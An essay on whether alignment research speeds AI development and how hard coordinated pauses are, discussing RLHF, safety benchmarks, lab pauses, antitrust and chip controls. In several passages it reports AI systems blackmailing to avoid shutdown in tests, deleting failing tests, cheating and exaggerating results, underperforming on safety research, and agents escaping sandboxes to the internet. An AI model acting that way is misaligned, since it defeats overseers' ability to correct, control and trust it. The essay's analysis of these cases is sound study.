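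Habryka's estimates imply a much larger speedup from RLHF as a whole. He thought ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, and if RLHF accounts for just over half of that, it brought AGI forward by at least a month. Part of the gap between the two estimates arises because Christiano was estimating one person's share of work that many people did. The rest depends mainly on how much of ChatGPT's success the two men attribute to RLHF, and neither the InstructGPT result nor Sydney settles that.

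### Counting the safety

Whether losing a month was justified depends on what the field gained in return. Sam Marks of Anthropic thinks Ngo lists the downsides carefully but assumes the benefits are close to zero. Marks accepts that alignment research makes AI more profitable. He thinks this is basically inevitable because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. For example, when a coding assistant deletes a failing test, the same fault annoys customers and worries safety researchers. But he thinks developers compete mainly on how intelligent their models are, so alignment adds less to sales than raw capability does.

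Some researchers have become much less worried. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer. But alignment research is not the only reason for such changes of mind. Language models learn a good deal about human values from training on human writing, and they would have done so even if nobody had worked on alignment.

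#### What kind of problem alignment is

People also disagree about whether today's research will be useful for superintelligence. *How hard a problem is alignment?* estimates that the field has put in 3,600 to 27,000 person-years of work, and that this is perhaps 10% to 20% of what is needed. If the field has put in 10,000 person-years, a middle figure, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000. These figures are very rough, since they come partly from asking chatbots.

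The post compares alignment with making steam engines safe, which took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. Engineers added valves, tested materials and inspected boilers, and each precaution made explosions a little rarer. If alignment is like that, RLHF was a useful early precaution even though it isn't enough alone. But alignment may be more like P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science that may need an idea nobody has had yet. In that case, most current research may contribute nothing to the solution, and even Christiano's four days would have helped very little. The post describes this second possibility as a little implausible but doesn't rule it out.

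#### Benchmarks that track capability

When a model scores higher on a safety test, the improvement may come from greater general capability rather than alignment research. For *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper, Richard Ren and colleagues gave dozens of models a general capability score based on standard tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and checked how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. Many followed it closely, including a popular test of truthfulness, so a company could have raised its models' safety scores just by making them more capable. Tests for flattery and for dangerous knowledge about weapons did not follow this pattern.

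A model that improves on a truthfulness test because it knows more really is more truthful in that respect. But safety researchers can't take credit for the improvement if it would have happened anyway. Suppose a new model scores ten points higher than the last one, and its general ability alone would predict a rise of eight. Alignment research then accounts for at most two points. The same reasoning applies to InstructGPT's lower rate of made-up information, but that improvement came from extra training on the same family of models, so we know the training caused it.

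### Training that carries over and training that doesn't

A safety score can also mislead if developers train on the test. Anthropic learned this after its Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this misbehavior largely to gaps in the models' safety training. Nearly all of that training was RLHF on ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools to act by itself. It had been enough while people mostly used Claude to chat, but it didn't carry over to agents.

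The researchers tried several remedies on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
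| More of these explained examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last method is the most encouraging. In training, the model only gave advice, yet it learned to behave better when it had to act, and it did better in a broader automated check for bad behaviour. Training on examples that closely resembled the test could reduce misbehaviour in the test without improving behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because developers lose a warning sign while most of the problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

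This is about the most favourable recent example for alignment research. Practice at giving ethical advice is unlikely to make a model much better at designing its successor, so the research does little to speed up AI development directly. It still speeds development up indirectly, because customers will give more work to an agent they trust. The researchers work at Anthropic, but they report the failures as well as the successes, and the successes came from methods that other labs can try.

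The gains from alignment research also have limits. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, and has shifted much of its effort from the long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks to problems in current models. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may soon reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Marks counts readable reasoning among the things that have gone well so far, but it is declining as models improve.

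### Getting AI to do the alignment research

The plan to have AI systems do alignment research raises an argument like the one over RLHF. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an experiment in which Claude, working autonomously, trained models to do better on public benchmarks for common alignment failures. In an earlier experiment, Claude looked for ways a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one.

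Ngo thinks automating alignment research will speed up AI self-improvement far more than its supporters expect, because alignment and capabilities research both consist largely of designing experiments, writing code and training models. He says that if labs had automated alignment research a few years ago, it might easily have produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

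Ngo expects scalable oversight, Marks's own field, to repeat the history of RLHF. AI companies can already train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but they have few ways to grade other tasks. Ngo predicts that better grading methods will be good enough to train today's models on these other tasks, making the models more capable, but not good enough to supervise much stronger models. Marks needs the same methods for safety, for instance to check whether an AI's report on an incident is accurate. He admits that some of his work makes models more commercially valuable, and that he would therefore have to argue with colleagues before publishing it.

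#### How fast the labs are moving

AI is already speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the question, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

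The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Still, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems by themselves, is less than a year away.

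METR measured how fast models are becoming more capable, but nobody has a comparable figure for alignment. Automation helps only if it speeds up alignment research by a larger factor than capabilities research. Suppose that without automation, AGI is 48 months away and alignment needs 60 months of work, leaving the field 12 months short. If automation doubles the speed of both, AGI arrives in 24 months and the field does 48 months' worth of alignment work, which is still 12 months short. If alignment research goes only 1.5 times as fast, the shortfall grows to 24 months' worth of work. To finish before AGI arrives, alignment research would have to go 2.5 times as fast as before.

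#### Checking the automated researchers

Alignment research may add more speed than safety. AI systems improve fastest at tasks whose results somebody can check, and alignment research is hard to check. Anthropic calls measuring success in alignment research "enormously challenging". Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents working on very hard tasks while other AI systems review their work. Agents that cheated and exaggerated achieved less than the others, but their work looked better. Reviewers often missed the cheating unless they were told to look for it and what type to look for. A lab will eventually notice if its automated researchers have failed to make a model faster, but it may not notice if they have failed to make one honest.

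An automated researcher might also put less effort into safety work than into other work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If models do this without their developers noticing, automation will favour capabilities research even where safety research needs the same skills. Ngo thinks Anthropic already relies so heavily on AI help that it can't reliably tell whether its current models are deceiving it.

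METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report are an outside check on how much alignment research has achieved so far. In October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to claim its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

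If METR is right, the main thing keeping people safe from these models is a limit on their abilities, and the labs are removing that limit about twice as fast as they used to. Leike, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science team, says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because models aren't really superhuman yet. Alignment research has made today's systems better behaved, and some of that improvement carries over to new situations. Whether the research will prove worth the speed it adds to AI development depends on systems that don't exist yet, so neither Marks nor Ngo can prove his case from the evidence so far.

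Christiano, whose early work began the argument, has joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026, speaking as a private citizen, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises the remaining hope, which is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. Christiano also wants the labs to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a half-finished superintelligence, and a lab that then noticed its own models misbehaving could no longer slow down.

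## How much harder is it to slow AI down?

Christiano's pause would require rival labs to slow down together. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts found that most of the AI safety researchers she knew dismissed this sort of restraint without much thought. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) accused them of a double standard. They had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but when somebody suggested stopping people from building a dangerous one, they objected that this would mean coordinating a lot of people.

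Grace tentatively thought that slowing AI down would be good, but she mainly wanted people to consider it before rejecting it. Her idea of slowing down was broader than a pause. It included cutting general funding for AI, moving effort from riskier projects to safer ones, and halting one kind of work until somebody could show it was safe.

### The reasons for not trying

Some people told Grace that campaigning for slower progress would turn AI researchers against the safety community. She answered that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that many of them already took the danger seriously. She added that anyone still worried about damaging relations with researchers could leave the campaigning to people outside the community.

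Others thought the public would never be convinced. Grace cited a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. She had also found it easy to discuss the risk with strangers, including a make-up artist at Sephora. One reader replied that their friends and family thought they were crazy.

A third group expected a huge effort to delay AI by only a couple of years. Grace thought even one year could be valuable, because eight billion people would live through it and would need to spend only a tiny fraction of their time on the problem. Public opinion can also change quickly, as it did when Covid was spreading in February 2020.

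Grace was least worried about ignorant regulators. She pointed out that people need to understand much less about a car to break it than to make it run well, and that clumsy rules slow industries down all the time. This directly challenges the claim that speeding AI up is easier than slowing it down. But stopping one lab doesn't stop the others, and most people who want to slow AI down don't have access to any of the labs.

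She also suspected that some people had unspoken motives, such as hoping AI would arrive in time to save their own lives or finding the science too interesting to oppose. Many also disliked conflict. Asking someone else to stop feels hostile in a way that starting a project doesn't, which may be another reason worried people founded labs.

### Whether AI is an arms race

The most common objection was that if careful labs slow down, careless ones will win. Grace answered it with a simple game theory model of an arms race. Two players each decide whether to build weapons, which costs one unit. If only one builds, that player takes all ten units the other owns. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and both end up one unit poorer than if neither had.

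AI is different because it may also destroy the player who builds it. Suppose that if either player builds AI, there is a 50% chance that both lose all ten units. A player's average result is then as follows.

| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6 | −1 |
| **You hold back** | −10 | 0 |

Now each player does best by copying the other. If each expects the other to show restraint, neither has a reason to abandon it, so they need trust more than enforcement.

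The result depends on the chance of disaster, *p*. Building alone brings 9 − 20*p* on average, which is positive only if *p* is below 45%. Below that level, the game is an ordinary arms race again. Above 90%, neither player should build, even if the other does.

The model supports the pessimists less than it may seem to. Few people think the risk is as high as 45%, but that threshold depends on payoffs Grace made up, and extinction is much worse than losing a race. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the threshold falls to about 8%, which is within the range the median researcher gave. A lab leader who puts the risk at 2% would then race, while one who puts it at 20% would hold back if the others did. New evidence of danger could therefore make an agreement easier to keep as well as to reach. With more than two players, however, one optimist can break the agreement,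 as in the unilateralist's curse.

Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which labs divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and a careful lab has a rival that puts all its effort into capabilities. The careful lab still does best by working only on safety, even though it gives up any chance of winning, because half of its safety work also helps the rival. Grace doesn't think her models are very good. They show that racing may be a mistake even for a lab that dislikes its rival's values, but they don't show that it usually is.

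### How long earlier restraint lasted

Grace listed about ten valuable technologies that people had held back over safety or ethics, among them nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and some vaccines. She noted that technologies can also be slow to arrive when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from the mould until 1939. She concluded that economic forces are weaker than people think.

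Her examples have a more mixed history than the list suggests. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The moratorium held for about seven months, until a conference of roughly 140 people at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years. The moratorium succeeded, but the field was small and depended on public money, and the researchers were agreeing to a short delay.

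Physicists struggled at first to keep nuclear fission research secret. In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish work on chain reactions, but the attempt failed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. A second attempt succeeded in 1940, after American physicists set up a committee to vet papers before journals printed them. Grace describes a scheme that let authors send a paper to a journal to establish their priority, then delay publication indefinitely, which partly solved the problem of rewarding people for holding back. The secrecy lasted through the war, but it was meant to slow Germany down, and the United States meanwhile built the bomb as fast as it could.

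A single agency can hold a technology back for much longer. In 1979, the US Food and Drug Administration adopted a rule against vaccines for strep A, a bacterium that Grace says kills 500,000 people a year, after an early trial had raised fears that they could cause rheumatic fever. The agency kept the rule for more than 25 years. Grace describes this as a ban on human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, which is too strong, because American researchers began a small trial in 1999, several years before the agency repealed the rule. Nobody had to negotiate with a rival to keep the rule, and few companies were pushing to end it.

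Treaties have a weaker record when nobody checks compliance. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, but it secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme into the early 1990s. Restraint on human gene editing has held up better, even though no single global treaty covers it. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison. His rivals also had little to lose by falling behind him. An AI lab that breaks an agreement, however, could gain customers and a better model, which would put pressure on everyone else to break it too.

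### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, who was working on alignment at DeepMind, replied to Grace that slowing down could increase the danger. If chips and algorithms kept improving while labs held back, he argued, the resulting overhang would make it easier for a later misaligned AI to take over. He quoted an old joke among AI safety researchers that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

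This is a better objection to a pause in training than to some of Grace's other proposals. A general fall in AI funding would slow progress in chips and algorithms too. And if people use a two-year pause to improve security and alignment, they may be better off even if progress afterwards is faster.

Shah's other main worry was that restraint would restrict careful companies more than careless ones. If the public demanded limits on the computing power of AGI companies, the limits might apply to the labs that talk openly about AGI and have safety teams. A company that doesn't believe in the danger could try to avoid them by saying it was only building powerful tools.

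A rule that mainly slows careful labs can do substantial harm. Suppose a careful lab and a careless one are equally likely to reach AGI first, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful lab wins and 20% if the careless one does. The overall risk is 15%. If the rule cuts the careful lab's chance of winning to 25%, the overall risk rises to 17.5%. To bring it back to 15%, the time gained would have to cut the chance of catastrophe from each lab by about a seventh.

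Shah's point therefore weakens Grace's claim that regulators don't need to understand AI. Regulators can slow the industry down without understanding it, but they need some understanding to avoid slowing the wrong companies. A rule based on computing power or tested abilities would be harder to escape than one based on what a company says it is building. The European Union's AI Act already uses computation as one criterion for deciding which models face its strictest requirements.

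Shah also said that his time was limited and that he would rather spend it getting people to use good alignment techniques than trying to stop AGI. He was at least comparing two plans, a step missing from the politician's syllogism. But an alignment researcher has a comparative advantage in alignment, and a lawyer or diplomat making the same comparison might reach the opposite conclusion.

### Appeals to stop

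The Future of Life Institute made the best-known attempt to stop the race in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. Its open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* quotes the signatories' complaint that labs were racing to build digital minds that nobody, "not even their creators", could understand or reliably control.

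More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. No frontier lab paused in response, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month. A pause required every leading lab to agree, including the signatories' rivals, while Musk could start a lab on his own.

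In October 2025 the institute tried again with a much shorter statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The labs carried on, and by December 2026 no major AI power had adopted the ban.

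Signatures are a poor measure of effort because signing is so easy. People also agree more easily on a principle than on when to apply it. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for labs to pause together when a model fails a safety test, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AGI labs should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Respondents could agree without deciding what counts as sufficiently dangerous, but a lab that is about to miss a release date has to decide this before it knows whether to pause.

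### One lab can pause by itself

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI showed that a lab could stop some of its own work quickly. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it blocked its strongest models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet in its research clusters, then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring the models took about 20% as much computing power as the models themselves used.

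Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the pause.

Anthropic did not follow. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It relied on a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. METR later found Anthropic's assessment of misalignment inadequate to rule out the danger. Both companies may have been sincere, but their disagreement shows why the 93% in the survey might not be able to agree on an actual pause.

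OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run found a gap in the filtering and reached the live internet. The agent was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it first stopped the affected run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

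The incident happened on 20 September, and the wider pause began within a week. On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed training its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and the models found new routes to the internet. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

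During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

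OpenAI made these real sacrifices without a law or treaty requiring it to. Stopping one lab for a few weeks is therefore not much harder than launching a product. The pauses also changed how the company trains its models, so they helped steer AI more than you would expect from their length.

They probably did much less to slow the industry, because when a leading lab pauses, it delays the frontier only until a rival catches up. Speeding up has no such limit, since every month the leader gains advances the frontier by a month.

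OpenAI also sped up soon after slowing down. On 7 August it decided that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, which was one of its reasons for caution that month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the rating and described the safeguards the model would need for release. OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September, about five weeks after the first warning. Demand was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped new sign-ups for its $200 subscription, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

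### Why the labs did not pause together

In June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

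They were asking for the ability to slow down, which is a smaller request than slowing down now. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". That wording could be a way of putting the matter off, but Mowshowitz, who wrote the post, argues that governments and companies won't be able to coordinate when they need to unless they prepare in advance.

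Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that everybody may be safer if the labs slow down together, but any lab that slows down alone risks defeat. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. In Grace's game, people who think this way should be willing to hold back if they can trust the others to do the same.

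On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Grace had guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admitted having little evidence. Four of them now said they were convinced. Nearly three months later they had not announced a joint pause, and METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Grace's guess looks too optimistic, although three months is a short time to negotiate a pause.

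Antitrust law gave them another reason to hesitate. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now runs Musk's AI business. They argue that antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to slow down because consumers then get less for their money, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

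The plaintiffs object to the labs making an agreement among themselves, which a joint pause would require, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't object if a company slows down by itself or asks the government for regulation. Meanwhile, lawmakers behind three states' laws on frontier AI have urged the labs to create a framework for pacing development by mutual agreement.

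Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let the labs discuss safety. Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The experts have a point, because companies that already lead a market might like an agreement that made it harder for anyone to catch up. But the law makes slowing down harder for reasons unrelated to the technology. A lab is free to train a bigger model, but labs that agree not to may have to defend the agreement in court, and even a suit that fails takes time and money. Congress or the regulators could remove some of this difficulty.

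### What governments have agreed

On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These measures may make AI safer, but they don't limit how fast the companies develop it.

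The United States and China have also started to talk about AI. After a summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this.

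A channel for reporting incidents could help build the trust that Grace's game requires. But it doesn't let either side check whether the other has slowed down. Without such checks, one side can secretly break an agreement, as the Soviet Union did when it kept developing germ weapons after signing a treaty that banned them.

Lawmakers in Congress were stepping up efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI now says that pacing will need government action as well as cooperation between labs. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes detailed proposals for giving advanced AI to people who defend computer networks, and promises proposals on pacing "soon".

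The table compares these attempts with two decisions that sped AI up.

| Step | Who had to agree | How long it took or lasted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | All leading labs, or governments | Asked for at least six months | No lab paused |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Governments | Asked for an open-ended ban | No major AI power adopted it |
| OpenAI's first pause, 2026 | OpenAI | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | More monitoring and tighter security |
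| OpenAI's second pause, 2026 | OpenAI | About four weeks at most | Training without live internet access |
| Amodei's joint slowdown, 2026 | At least four labs | Agreement in principle within a day | No joint pause by early December, and a lawsuit |
| White House accord, 2026 | The companies and the president | First deadlines after three months | Promises of safety teams and audits |
| US–China talks, 2026 | Two governments | September to November so far | A dialogue and an incident channel |
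| *Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, 2019* | Two companies | About three months after the demonstration for Gates | $1 billion, and later a supercomputer for GPT-3 |
| *Release of GPT-6 Astra, 2026* | OpenAI | About five weeks after the first warning | A stronger model on the market |

The number of parties that have to agree explains much of the pattern. One company could pause for two weeks or release a model in five weeks. The four labs agreed within a day that slowing down was a good idea, but they have not yet agreed on who should stop what, or for how long. The two public appeals, which needed the most agreement, had the least effect.

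The comparison exaggerates a little how much harder it is to slow AI down than to speed it up. A single model release can fail too, and hundreds of companies have tried to speed AI up with little effect. The table also can't show slow changes in opinion. In 2023 most of the pressure for a pause came from outside the leading labs, but by 2026 the labs' own leaders were asking for one. Some critics of an early slowdown had predicted that slowing down would become easier after a clear warning, and the break-in at Hugging Face seems to have been one.

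### A few companies make the chips

Limits on chips might need fewer people to agree. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that computer chips are a key point of intervention. If no company anywhere could get huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them, he said, the AI race could not continue at anything like its present pace. He thinks the heads of AI companies want somebody to defuse the race but wrongly believe that nobody can.

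The supply chain for AI chips is unusually narrow. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the chips used for frontier AI. If either refused to sell, nearly every lab would slow down at once, including labs that had never agreed to a pause. This partly reverses the usual imbalance, in which slowing AI down is harder than speeding it up.

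Governments have already used this power. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China without waiting for its allies. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment too. Three governments were enough to make it much harder for Chinese companies to get the best chips. But they aimed to hold back only China, and Axios reported in July 2026 that Chinese models that anyone can download were catching up.

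Limits on chip production would also partly answer Shah's worry about an overhang, because fewer unused chips could pile up during a pause in training. But algorithms would still improve, and labs would keep the chips they already have. A limit would therefore slow progress gradually and might have to become stricter over time.

The suppliers have no commercial reason to impose such a limit, so governments would have to do it, and the American government would have to restrain its own labs as well as China's. That would be much harder than the export controls. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on optimism about AI, and many officials fear that if America slowed down alone, it would let China take the lead.

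## How to choose when most available actions speed AI up

Few people can cut off the supply of chips or broker an agreement between rival labs. Most people who worry about AI face smaller decisions, such as which job to take, which project to fund and which results to publish. The politician's syllogism skips the step of comparing the options, and some writers have proposed tests to help people do it. Others expect people to compare options badly and would prefer that they follow fixed rules.

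### Getting the protection before the danger

In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from other technologies. He thought we probably couldn't prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. For instance, better vaccines should come before new biological weapons. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because a ban can help even if some people get around it, just as locks on a house are worth having even if they won't stop a determined burglar.

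A project passes Bostrom's test if it shortens the time people are exposed to a danger without protection. Suppose terrorists will be able to design a deadly virus in six years, and vaccine makers will need eight years before they can respond fast enough, leaving a gap of two years. A project that brings the vaccines forward by three years and the viruses by one closes the gap. A project that brings the vaccines forward by two years and the viruses by three widens the gap to three years, even though it also speeds up vaccines.

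Protective projects have one advantage, which is that a single backer is enough to start them. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg points out that this turns the unilateralist's curse, in which one mistaken optimist is enough to cause harm, into a blessing when the project is good. If ten funders each have an 80% chance of wrongly rejecting a good vaccine project, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one pays for it is still about 89%.

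It is hard to tell which projects are protective. Ronald Reagan wanted to shield the United States from Soviet missiles, but many analysts thought a shield would make America less afraid of retaliation and so more likely to attack first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a leading military power might attack early if it expected its rivals to develop the same defences. Experts also miss dangers. In the 1960s, according to Sandberg, Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no use for it. American engineers translated it and used it to develop a stealth bomber.

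Even good forecasters would often get the answer wrong, because the test depends on the difference between two uncertain dates. If evaluators' estimates of the two dates are each typically off by two years, and the errors are independent, then about 36% of the time they will wrongly conclude that the project that widens the gap by a year helps.

The most awkward example is in Bostrom's own 2002 paper, which used his rule to recommend getting superintelligence early. He listed it among the technologies especially worth promoting because he thought we would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help us survive others, such as self-replicating nanobots. Nielsen suspects that people's verdicts depend on the danger they hear about most, which was nanotechnology then and is AI now. But he also finds it plausible that we will need superintelligence to develop protective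 technologies.

Sandberg expects the approach to work best when a technology acts directly on the danger, and worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. AI is a general-purpose technology. Agreeing that a method for controlling powerful AI should arrive before powerful AI does is much easier than saying which projects make that more likely, as the argument over RLHF shows. Nielsen recommends that several independent evaluators regularly reassess each line of work. This would catch some mistakes, but a lab can't take back a method it has already published.

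### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has tried to find protective projects that people can start easily. He set out the idea in "My techno-optimism", an essay responding to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, as Fortune (2023) reported. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin calls it "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to build technologies that make defence easier than attack without giving more power to a central authority, so that safety does not depend on the good guys being in charge.

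This makes the politician's syllogism less dangerous by giving people better options. Someone who feels they must do something can work on air filters, secure software or vaccines without any AI lab agreeing to it. Buterin's charitable fund, Balvi, paid for the company PopVax to develop an open-source Covid vaccine. The vaccine is heading for clinical trials in Australia, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push*. If the trials succeed, manufacturers anywhere could learn to make it.

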